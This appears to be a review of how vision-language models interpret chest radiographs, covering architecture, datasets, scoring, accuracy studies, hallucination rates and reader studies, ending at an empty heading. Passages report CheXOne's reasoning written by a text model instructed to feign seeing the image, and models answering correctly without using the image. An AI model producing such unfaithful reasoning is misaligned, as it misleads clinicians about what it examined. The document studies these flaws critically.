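# Chest radiograph interpretation by vision-language models: reliability, internal representations and safe clinical use

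## Chest radiographs, the models that read them, and how they are scored

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is a flat picture of the heart, lungs, ribs and large blood vessels. A radiographer makes it by sending a short burst of X-rays through the chest onto a detector. The examination is cheap and quick, and it accounts for about 40% of the 3.6 billion diagnostic X-ray examinations done each year, according to *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024). A radiologist usually reads the film and writes a short report for the doctor who ordered it.

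Vision-language models (VLMs) are language models that also receive an image and write text about it. Given a chest radiograph, a VLM can answer a question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" or draft the whole report. The text is equally fluent whether the findings are right or wrong, so a hospital needs another way to decide which outputs to trust and which to flag or correct.

### What the film shows and what the radiologist writes

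X-rays pass easily through air and poorly through bone or metal, so lungs appear dark, ribs and metal devices white, and blood, muscle and fluid grey. Structures along the same path of the beam overlap in the image. The heart hides part of the left lung, the diaphragm hides the lowest part of both lungs, and the ribs cross almost everything. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, cite a small pneumothorax and a mass behind the heart as findings that even a radiologist may struggle to locate from a written description.

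The patient's position also changes the image. Radiographers prefer to take the frontal view with the patient standing and the beam entering from behind. If the patient is too ill to stand, they use a portable machine at the bedside and the beam enters from the front, which magnifies the heart's shadow. If the patient lies flat, free fluid spreads out behind the lung instead of pooling at its base. A lateral view, taken from the side, shows some findings that the frontal view hides, such as a small effusion behind the diaphragm.

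A few findings recur in research on these models. A pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, the gap between the lung and the chest wall. The lung pulls away from the wall, and its edge appears as a thin white line with only black beyond it. A pleural effusion is fluid in the same gap. In a standing patient, the fluid sinks and blunts the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. Atelectasis is part of the lung that has lost its air and shrunk. It appears as a grey band or patch, often low in the lung, and can look much like pneumonia. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, which radiologists commonly judge by whether the heart's shadow is wider than half the chest. A nodule is a roundish spot up to 3 cm across, which may be an old scar or an early cancer.

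Lines and tubes are devices that staff have put into the patient, such as breathing tubes, feeding tubes, catheters in large veins and drains in the pleural space. The radiologist mostly reports where the tip of each device lies. A typical sentence, from the output of an earlier Microsoft model in *MAIRA-1* (2023), is "Endotracheal tube terminates 5 cm above the carina". The carina is the fork where the windpipe divides.

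The written report has a fairly fixed layout. The Indication section gives the reason for the examination, Technique lists the views, and Comparison lists the earlier films the radiologist consulted. Findings describes what the film shows, including relevant findings that are absent ("no pneumothorax"). Impression gives the conclusion and any recommendation.

A finding is something a reader can observe on the film, while a diagnosis usually requires other information too. Pneumonia is the standard example, since a doctor infers it from a patch of grey together with fever and a cough. When Bannur and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite reports as lists of visible findings and told it to leave out speculation, it removed more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia but kept over 90% of the mentions of atelectasis and cardiomegaly.

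Radiologists also compare films with earlier ones and choose which findings to report. Whether an effusion is new, stable or shrinking often matters more to the treating doctor than its presence, and a single film can't show that. Because the report answers the question in the Indication, a radiologist may leave out a minor finding that has no bearing on it. Both habits cause problems when reports are used to train a model.

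### From pixels to words

Most of these models follow one plan. MAIRA-2, which Microsoft researchers built for chest radiographs and released openly, makes a good worked example.

The process begins with an image encoder. Software scales the film until its shorter side measures 518 pixels, crops a square from the middle and cuts it into 37 rows of 37 patches, 1,369 in all, each 14 by 14 pixels. If the shorter side of the film covers about 35 cm, a patch spans a little under a centimetre, so a small nodule may fall inside a single patch. The encoder is a neural network with 87 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of its surroundings. Bannur and colleagues trained the encoder on about 1.4 million radiographs and then left it fixed while they trained the rest of the model, which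 cannot recover any detail the encoder loses.

The adapter, a small network of four layers, then converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. Its outputs are the image tokens. The prompt mixes these with text tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. MAIRA-2's prompt always contains the current frontal film. It can also contain the lateral film, the previous frontal film with its report, and the Indication, Technique and Comparison sections, with "N/A" in place of any missing text section.

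Most of the tokens come from images, and three films alone take up 4,107. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, counted 3,358 tokens in an average MAIRA-2 sample, including the radiologist's findings. Other designs use fewer tokens per image. Google's MedGemma 1.5 uses 256 for an image of 896 by 896 pixels, according to the figures in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

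The mixed sequence then enters the decoder, the language model proper. MAIRA-2's decoder has 32 layers and 7 billion parameters, and its training started from Vicuna, an open text-only chat model. At every layer the decoder holds one vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This vector is the token's hidden state. A layer does two things to it. An attention step gathers information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, which is how the content of the image reaches the positions where words will appear. A second step then processes each token separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received instead of replacing it:

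*hidden state after the layer = hidden state before the layer + the layer's output*

The running sum is called the residual stream. Information that an early layer adds to it stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A researcher with access to the weights can copy the vector, or add to it, at any layer.

After the last layer, the decoder takes the hidden state of the final token and computes from it a score *z* for every entry in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

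*p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)*

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the decoder again. Always picking the most probable token yields the same text every time; drawing at random according to the probabilities yields variants.

To write a full report, the decoder repeats this loop until it produces an end marker. A yes/no answer uses the same loop, but the prompt ends in a question and the first token or two give the answer. MAIRA-2 was trained to write reports and locate phrases on the film, but not to answer yes/no questions. CheXOne, a model from Stanford, can both write reports and answer yes/no questions. In *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask it questions with lettered options such as "(A) Yes (B) No" and obtain reports from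 the same weights by changing the instruction.

A yes/no answer also comes with a graded score. The Yes/No margin is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" at the token where the model answers, which equals *z_Yes − z_No* because the sum in the formula cancels. Margins of +0.1 and +8 both produce the word "Yes". Reports are harder to score this way. Whether a pneumothorax is reported as present may depend on whether the token "no" comes before the word, and a finding that the text never mentions receives no answer.

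Training adjusts the parameters so that the decoder gives a higher probability to each next token of the radiologist's report. Bannur and colleagues trained MAIRA-2 on 510,848 samples from 226,077 patients. In 14% of the samples, boxes marked where the findings were on the image, and the model learned to produce these boxes using extra coordinate tokens. The training objective gives every token the same weight, so the "no" in "no pneumothorax" counts as much as a choice between "clear" and "unremarkable".

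A model trained on radiologists' reports learns their habits along with the findings. When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without earlier films or the Comparison section, it still mentioned comparisons in close to 75% of its reports, about the same rate as in the dataset. Such statements are hallucinations because the image does not support them, however plausible they sound. Much of MAIRA-2's elaborate prompt is there to prevent them.

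### General, medical and reinforcement-trained models

General models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL learn from broad collections of text and images in which medicine is a small part. Medically tuned models are usually general models trained further on medical data, but the kinds of medical data vary a good deal. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes adapting the image encoder with over 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them microscope images of tissue. Chest films made up under 1% (231,483). In *Lingshu* (2025), Xu, Chan and colleagues trained the model of that name, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, on more than twelve types of medical image. They trained it first on short captions with the language model frozen, then on richer captions, and finally on instructions.

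LLaVA-Rad is specialised for chest radiographs. In *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model*, Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained its encoder on pairs of films and reports, then trained the model to write findings from the film alone, and added the Indication in a third stage. They withheld the Indication in the second stage so that the decoder would have to rely on the image. *CARE-X* (2026) describes RadVLM, a model from Zurich, as trained jointly on worked examples of report writing, classification and localisation, without reinforcement learning.

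Reinforcement learning replaces the worked example with a score. CheXOne went through ordinary training first and then through a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question the model generates eight outputs. A reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of outputs that beat the group's average and lowers that of the rest. The size of the push is the advantage:

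*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so Zhang and colleagues kept only one fifth of the questions, those whose rewards varied most.

Every CheXOne output receives a point for correct format. A multiple-choice answer receives another point if it is right, a box receives the fraction by which it overlaps the true box, and a report receives a score derived from RadCliQ, an automatic measure of how closely it matches the radiologist's report. None of these rewards assesses the reasoning that CheXOne writes before its answer. A text-only language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the examples of reasoning used in CheXOne's first training stage. It was given the radiologist's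 report and the correct answer but not the radiograph, and was instructed to write as though it were looking at the image.

Reinforcement learning seems to help in some set-ups but not others. CheXOne's accuracy on ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test on chest films, rose from 0.892 to 0.962 after its second training stage, which used reinforcement learning, although CheXOne had also been trained on ReXVQA's training questions. Xu and colleagues tried the same method on the 7-billion-parameter Lingshu with 100,000 medical examples and found no average gain. They suspect that it improved verbal reasoning but not the extraction of visual detail. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues also froze the image encoder at this stage and still saw an improvement. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the suspected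 weakness by rewarding the correct location of anatomical regions.

The medical and reinforcement-trained categories overlap. Google's team used reinforcement learning for all of MedGemma's final training on images because they found that it generalised better than training on worked examples. The table lists the main open models. Its entry for RadVLM is the version that *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) studied.

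| Model | Built on | Parameters | Medical training data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | Vicuna | 7 billion | 510,848 samples, chest only | No |
| LLaVA-Rad | Vicuna | 7 billion | 697,435 film-report pairs, chest only | No |
| RadVLM | Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | Chest reports, labels and locations | No |
| Lingshu | Qwen2.5-VL | 7 or 32 billion | 5.05 million samples, many image types | Experimental variant only |
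| MedGemma | Gemma 3 | 4 or 27 billion | Over 33 million pairs, mostly pathology | Yes |
| CheXOne | Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 14.7 million samples, chest only | Yes |

### The datasets and their labels

Four public collections supply much of the data for training and testing. MIMIC-CXR, from a Boston hospital, pairs films with radiologists' free-text reports, so it is the usual choice for report writing. CheXpert, from Stanford, has 14 labels per study and a training set of 225,008 radiographs, according to *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025). ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 frontal films and 14 disease labels. SIIM-ACR, from a 2019 Kaggle competition, covers only pneumothorax, and annotators outlined each pneumothorax on the film.

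Results reported as performance on MIMIC-CXR can come from different tests. Bannur and colleagues tested on 2,461 samples and included the earlier films, while Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested on 3,314 single frontal films and used reports without references to earlier films.

The labels are a bigger problem. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that few collections contain the judgements of experts who examined each image in order to label it. The original labels of MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 came from software that searched radiologists' reports for mentions of each finding. The software can misread a negation or a hedge ("cannot exclude a small effusion"), but better software would fix only part of the problem. A radiologist may have left out a visible finding because everyone already knew about it. The radiologist may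 also have relied on the lateral view, an earlier film or the patient's history, so a label can be correct for the patient even when the finding is not visible on the one frontal film that the model receives. Radiologists also make mistakes, which the software copies into the labels.

When labels are taken from reports, a report that does not mention a nodule leaves that label missing, and a researcher must either drop the case or count it as negative. Errors can also pass from labels to reports. Some of LLaVA-Rad's sources had labels but no reports, so Zambrano Chaves and colleagues used GPT-4 to write reports from the labels. They trained only the encoder on this text and used MIMIC-CXR's real reports for the later stages.

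### Scoring answers

Suppose a model answers "Is there a pneumothorax?" for 100 films, ten of which show one. The numbers are invented.

| | Model answers Yes | Model answers No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Pneumothorax absent | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the model labels positive, here 6 of 10, or 0.60. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it labels negative, here 81 of 90, or 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 0.75. Plain accuracy is 87%, but a model that always answered "No" would reach 90%. That model's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, as it would be for any model that always gives the same answer.

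Many papers instead report F1, which is twice the product of recall and precision divided by their sum. Precision is the share of "Yes" answers that are right, here 6 of 15, or 0.40, and F1 is 0.48. F1 depends heavily on how common the finding is. If the same model read 50 positive and 50 negative films with the same recall and specificity, its F1 would rise to 0.71.

The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 scored an average F1 of 89.5 over five findings on a MIMIC-CXR test set whose labels radiologists had checked, but 41.5 on another MIMIC-CXR test set with the original software-generated labels. The other five models in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Pro and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, also scored more than 45 points lower on the second set. The gap may come partly from noisy labels, but the two sets also contained different cases, and Google's team dropped missing and uncertain labels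 from the checked set while counting them as negative in the other. Dropping them probably raises the share of positive cases, which by itself raises F1. The two scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from noisy labels.

Unlike the measures so far, AUROC does not depend on the threshold between Yes and No. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. With ten positive and 90 negative films there are 900 such pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the positive film has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5. If the Yes/No margin is used as the score, a model that answers "No" to all 100 films can still have a high AUROC, provided its margins are less negative for the films that show a pneumothorax.

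Calibration is the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is correct on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A common measure, the expected calibration error, groups answers by similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. If its confidences are all twenty points too high, its AUROC is unaffected, but a doctor who relies on them will overestimate how often the model is right.

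### Scoring reports

Reports are harder to score because two radiologists can describe the same film correctly in different words. Older measures count shared phrases (BLEU, ROUGE), matching finding labels (CheXbert F1) or matching medical terms and relations (RadGraph F1). RadCliQ combines several of these into an index fitted to radiologists' judgements. RadFact, from the MAIRA-2 team, uses a language model to check whether each sentence in one report is supported by the other. Its logical precision is the share of sentences in the generated report that the radiologist's report supports, and its logical recall is the share of sentences in the radiologist's report that the generated report supports.

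GREEN goes a step further and sorts the mistakes. A language model of 7 billion parameters compares the draft with the radiologist's report and counts clinically significant errors of six types, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues list:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier film that the radiologist did not make
- a missing comparison

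The score is the number of matching findings divided by the total number of matching findings and significant errors. A draft with three matching findings, one false finding and one missing finding scores 3/5, or 0.6.

There is decent evidence for this way of scoring. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues had GPT-4 count errors of the same six types in 200 drafts that six radiologists had already marked. GPT-4's rank correlation with the radiologists' counts of significant errors was above 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement), while ROUGE, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ did not exceed 0.57. The weaker GPT-3.5 overcounted errors and agreed with the radiologists much less, so the GPT-4 result may not hold for the smaller model that GREEN uses as its judge.

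GREEN also scores drafts without using the film, so a draft can lose points for a false finding when it correctly mentions an old rib fracture that the radiologist left out. Scores from different studies should also be compared with care. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues focused on the first four error types because they had filtered references to earlier films out of their data, but invented comparisons with earlier films are one of the more common errors these models make.

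## How often the reported findings are right

Published scores for these models range from under 1% to nearly 99%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the task, the finding the model had to detect and how the researchers counted errors, so readers need to know all three to interpret a score.

### Questions with listed answers

Models are most accurate when they choose from a short list of answers. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that CheXOne correctly answered 94.7% of ReXVQA's questions about which finding is present, 98.8% of those about which finding is absent, and 88.3% of those about size and shape. It was weaker at judging change over time, with only 64.6% of its answers correct when it was asked how a finding had developed between two films from another dataset.

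Choosing from a list of options is also easier than reading a film. One sample question asks which of four findings is absent: an effusion, patchy opacities, an enlarged heart or a rib fracture. Anyone who knows that rib fractures are the rarest of the four can make a good guess without looking at the film. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) examines correct answers reached without the image, using an image-swap audit in which three radiologists answered the same yes/no questions as the models.

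*ReXVQA* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma answered 83.8% correctly on a sample of 200 cases, against 77.3% for the best of three radiology residents. This result looks fragile, because Zhang and colleagues recorded 38.4% when they gave MedGemma the benchmark's questions about which finding is present. The first figure covers every type of question and the second only one, but a gap that wide suggests a difference in the prompt, the version of the model or the software that reads off the chosen letter. Neither number is safe to quote as MedGemma's accuracy until the cause is known.

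### Pneumothorax

*Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on a yes/no question about a single finding. In October and November 2025, radiologists in İzmir showed the models 10,675 SIIM-ACR films and asked them to return 1 if a pneumothorax was present or strongly suspected and 0 if not. All three models had a specificity above 0.90, but their recall was between 0.16 and 0.36, depending on the model and the size of the pneumothorax. Even among the 238 largest pneumothoraces, the best model found about a third.

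The highest accuracy was Gemini's 0.79. A model that returned 0 every time would have scored 0.78, because 77.7% of the films were negative.

The İzmir radiologists conclude that such models can't rule out a pneumothorax but may help to confirm one. The claim about confirmation seems too generous. Gemini's accuracy and its specificity of 0.95 imply a recall of about 0.23, so only about 57% of its positive answers were right. In a hospital where 5% of films show a pneumothorax, the same recall and specificity would mean that about 20% of positive answers were right.

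The frontier models of autumn 2026 do better, but unevenly. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested these models between 31 October and 26 November 2026 in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. For pneumothorax, they used 600 films, half of them showing a pneumothorax, from *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of 50,312 films annotated by 501 radiologists. The models could enlarge a region, adjust the contrast, or refer a case instead of deciding.

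| Model | Pneumothorax films called present | Films without one answered "absent" or referred | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% | 84.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.0% | 96.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.0% | 83.7% | 60.3% |

Labeling errors are unlikely to explain these misses, because a film counted as positive only if it was originally labeled as showing a pneumothorax and at least one radiologist had also marked the pneumothorax on the image. Image size may have contributed, since the test capped the longer side at 768 pixels and a pneumothorax can appear as a single thin line.

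Gurram and colleagues also tested the models on 48 pneumothorax films from SIIM-ACR, the collection used for the İzmir test, reduced to 256 pixels. Gemini 4 Argon detected the pneumothorax in 30, GPT-6 Astra in 14 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12. On this small, low-resolution sample, only Gemini clearly beat the previous year's recall.

The models' ranking changes with the finding. GPT-6 Astra missed most pneumothoraces but was the best of three models at finding focal abnormalities in a set of 76 cases from another collection. It was correct on 84.7% of the images from the 36 cases with a focal abnormality, compared with 65.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.9% for Gemini 4 Argon. Half of these images had been digitally edited somewhere away from the abnormality. Among the 40 films without a focal abnormality, GPT-6 Astra reported an abnormality in seven, Claude Opus 5.5 in ten and Gemini 4 Argon in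 five.

Having too few training examples can explain the worst failures. MedScope-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by Gurram and colleagues, called none of 100 pneumothorax films positive. Its first training stage had contained four pneumothorax images. After they added films from 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without to every stage, the retrained model found 53 of the 100, with five false alarms among 100 clear films. A later version, trained on more films, beat all three frontier models on the CheXthought films, with a mean of 83% in the table's last column, but it had an advantage because some of its training films came from the same source. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same total failure in two open models, which called none of 432 pneumothoraces positive.

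Few other scores for frontier models on chest films are available. Gurram and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1 only on a mixed set of chest films, colonoscopy, ultrasound and other images, and give no separate chest score. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.73 on a chest X-ray findings task, compared with 0.96 for naming the body part in a radiograph and 0.98 on questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. No published test seems to have measured how well the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models write full chest reports.

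### Lung nodules

A model that drafts a report has to detect abnormalities without being told which ones to look for. Mizuho Nishio and colleagues at Kobe University tested this in *Performance of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Lung Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs* (*American Journal of Roentgenology*, August 2026). They used 247 films from a Japanese collection, 154 with a single nodule confirmed by CT and 93 with none. The nodules averaged 17.3 mm across, according to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*. The researchers asked five of the six models for a concise report without mentioning nodules, and the sixth took no prompt. Two radiologists then decided whether each report described a nodule.

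| Model | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 71.0% | 49.1% |
| RadVLM | 11.0% | 100% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | 7.8% | 88.2% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 93.5% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma (4 billion) | 5.2% | 100% | 52.6% |
| CheXpert Plus model | 0.6% | 95.7% | 48.2% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is more discouraging than the recall figures. LLaVA-Rad has the highest recall, but it reported a nodule in 27% of the films that had one and 29% of the films that did not, so its reports gave no information about whether a nodule was there. RadVLM reported a nodule 17 times and MedGemma eight times, and both were right every time. The models found obvious nodules more often than subtle ones.

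None of the six was a frontier model of 2026, and a prompt that asked about nodules might have raised recall. Diagnostic Imaging reports a mean recall of 71% for radiologists and up to 89% for dedicated nodule software, but on a different set of films. Nishio and colleagues did not test human readers or dedicated software, so nobody knows how hard their films would have been for either.

### HalluCXR and the counting of errors

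In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) looked beyond single findings and counted every error they could detect. They ran six models on 856 frontal films from MIMIC-CXR with three prompts each, which gave 15,408 outputs. The first prompt asked for a description of all visible findings, the second asked whether a named finding was present, and the third asked for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that might explain the film). The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, three open models of 6 or 7 billion parameters, and BiomedCLIP, which only lists labels that match the image.

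By their count, 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs contained a hallucination, depending on the model, and 36.4% to 80.2% contained a severe one. BiomedCLIP had the lowest rate on both measures. Among the five models that write text, the lowest rates were 67.1% for any hallucination and 43.0% for a severe one.

Wang and Li sort errors into eight types:

- an invented finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
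- a wrong severity
- a faulty clinical inference
- generic template text
- a self-contradiction
- an invented detail

Each error also gets a grade from 1 to 3, where 3 means it could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding. Of the 44,888 errors, 50.3% were invented findings and 30.2% were omissions. Many researchers would not call an omission a hallucination. For example, *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of hallucination that excludes omissions.

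Two automatic methods counted the errors. The first, a keyword detector, searches each output for 12 findings, allows for phrases such as "no evidence of", and compares the result with MIMIC-CXR's software-generated labels. A finding in the output without a matching label counts as invented, unless the label is marked uncertain. A finding labelled positive that the output never mentions counts as an omission. The second method used a language model, Gemini, to list and grade the errors in each output by comparing it with the labels and the radiologist's report. Gemini judged the outputs of five models, including Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 also judged those five but not its own outputs, so its severe rate of 46.8% comes from the keyword detector alone.

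The detector agreed well with two co-authors who marked 250 outputs by hand (F1 of 0.959). The judge's F1 of 0.907 greatly overstates its reliability. Among the 210 outputs used to check it, the judge flagged 34 of the 38 that people found free of errors. The evidence for its severity grades is also weak. They were within one point of a person's grade 97.1% of the time, but on a three-point scale two grades can differ by more than one point only if one is a 1 and the other a 3. The severe rates are therefore less reliable than the overall rates. LLaVA-NeXT's severe rate is even higher than its overall rate, which is possible only because different methods produced the two numbers.

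The choice of prompt matters just as much. These are the keyword detector's rates:

| Model | Describe the film | Yes/no question | Differential diagnosis | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% | 71.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| InternVL2 | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% | 76.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% | 82.3% |
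| BiomedCLIP | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 61.9% |

The headline rate is the average across the three prompts. With yes/no questions alone, it would have ranged from 20.8% to 65.0%. The differential diagnosis prompt raises the rate somewhat unfairly, because a differential should include findings that may be absent, but the detector counts any finding that the text does not negate.

The yes/no column has a different flaw, which is that the correct answer was "Yes" for 79% of the questions. A model that always answered "Yes" would therefore be wrong 21% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest error rates in the column, both almost exactly 21%, but their balanced accuracies were 52.7% and 50.0%. GPT-5.1 made more errors but had the best balanced accuracy of the six models, 74.2%.

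Wang and Li claim that models hallucinate most severely on normal films. On the 153 normal films (those with no positive label), the detector found errors in 43.4% to 89.1% of the outputs from the five text-writing models. That error rate is a serious problem, but the claim about severity is weaker. It rests on the share of errors that were severe, which was 51.9% on normal films and 27.4% to 43.8% on abnormal ones. A normal film has no labelled finding to omit, so nearly all the errors are invented findings, which tend to be graded as severe. Per output, only Gemini 3 Flash had its highest rate of severe errors on normal films.

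Neither a model's stated confidence nor the length of its output reliably indicates whether the output contains an error. Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained an error. Outputs with errors were about three times as long as those without, and length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.782. But part of that figure reflects the type of prompt, because descriptions and differentials are both longer and more error-prone than yes/no answers. The AUROC fell to 0.645 among descriptions alone and to 0.449 among yes/no answers alone.

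When models are combined, requiring more of them to agree on a finding reduces inventions but increases omissions. When a finding counted if any of the six models mentioned it, the invention rate was 0.329 and the omission rate was 0.124. When at least three models had to agree, the invention rate fell to 0.054 and the omission rate rose to 0.530.

### How radiologists judged the drafts

Radiologists who read whole drafts have rated the models more favourably. Zhang and colleagues tested CheXOne in a reader study with five residents (radiologists in training) and six attendings (the senior radiologists who check and sign reports). In a blinded comparison, the attendings preferred CheXOne's draft in 30% of cases and the resident's in 45%, and called the two equal in 25%. Zhang and colleagues include the ties when they describe CheXOne's drafts as "comparable to or better than resident-written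 reports in 55% of cases"; counted the same way, the residents' reports were comparable to or better than CheXOne's in 70%.

The attendings changed the content of 47% of CheXOne's drafts and 45% of the residents' drafts, for instance to add a missed finding. A quarter of CheXOne's drafts needed no edits, compared with 30% of the residents'. These are good results for a model with 3 billion parameters.

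The drafts also saved residents time. They needed 65 seconds on average to edit a CheXOne draft, compared with 179 seconds to write a report from scratch. Attendings took about as long to check CheXOne's drafts (68 seconds) as the residents' (61 seconds). *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* describes an earlier study of the same design, with eight radiologists, that also found that residents saved time. The CheXOne study measured time, edits and opinions. It did not compare the finished reports with a separate reading of the films, so an error that both the model and the attending missed would not show up.

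Other reader studies also found that AI assistance saves time. Five radiologists at Mass General Brigham read 758 films first without an AI draft and then with one, and were faster with the draft, according to HospiMedica's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time*. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports that another hospital saved time by using AI drafts for all its plain X-rays in live practice between November 2023 and April 2024. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists who saw a 3-billion-parameter model's written reasoning finished reports sooner and felt more confident, though this is a benefit only when the reasoning is correct.

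Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, summarise two outside tests of Harrison.Rad 1, an earlier model from their company, Harrison.ai. In the first, radiologists at three hospitals looked for hallucinations in the output of four models. Harrison.Rad 1 had the lowest rate (5.7%), followed by Gemini 2.5 (10.8%) and MAIRA-2 (19.3%), while MedRAX had by far the highest (53.8%). In the second, held in 2025, participants rated 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. Harrison.ai has an incentive to choose flattering results, although its model scored well below the radiologists in the second test.

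Gemini's 10.8% is far below the 95.7% that Wang and Li's detector gave for Gemini 3 Flash's descriptions of films. The models and films differ, but the different counting rules probably account for most of the gap. The radiologists' preferences are a separate measure. The radiologists chose Gemini 2.5 least often of the four models, even though it had the second-lowest hallucination rate.

### The errors that matter most

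A missed urgent finding is the most dangerous error. A large pneumothorax can kill within hours, and a draft that leaves it out may lead a busy doctor to move on to the next film. Such findings are rare, so missing them barely affects a model's overall score. Only 21 of HalluCXR's 856 films had a confirmed pneumothorax. The models together failed to mention it 71.2% of the time, but missing all 21 would raise a model's overall error rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

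Invented findings harm patients when doctors act on them. An invented nodule can lead to a CT scan and months of worry, and an invented pneumothorax could lead to a needless chest drain. The problem is worst in settings such as screening, where most films are normal, because even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true findings.

Naming the wrong side is a rarer mistake. Location errors of all kinds made up 1,299 (3%) of the errors in HalluCXR, and InternVL2 produced 578 of them. Wang and Li give the wrong side as an example of a moderate error. That seems fair for a small effusion, but for a pneumothorax it could lead a clinician to insert the drain on the healthy side.

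An invented comparison with an earlier film is easy to overlook because it reads like routine reporting. If a draft calls an effusion "unchanged" when the model never saw an earlier film, a doctor may ignore fluid that appeared overnight. The attendings in the CheXOne study complained about such comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues treat them as a matter of style. HalluCXR has no separate category for invented comparisons.

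Most averages give all these errors the same weight. Suppose a film has four findings, including a pneumothorax and a minor band of atelectasis. A draft that misses only the pneumothorax has a GREEN score of 3/4, and so does a draft that misses only the atelectasis, provided the judge counts that omission as significant.

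## Whether answers and explanations depend on the image

A model can correctly answer a question about a radiograph without using the image, because the question names the finding and some findings are much more common than others. Such guesses raise a model's score on any test set where one answer is more common than the other, and in some test sets every radiograph shows the finding in question.

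Training may encourage models to ignore the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model that does so can do almost as well on the usual training objective as one that uses the image. The language model has already learned from so much text that it can predict many answers from the question alone, which leaves little error to train it to use the image. On questions from ten domains, at least one of five hosted models was right without the image 46.1% of the time. Some of that is luck, because five models get five chances at each question. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain.

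The direct way to find out whether a model uses the film is to change the film and keep the question the same.

### Swapping the film

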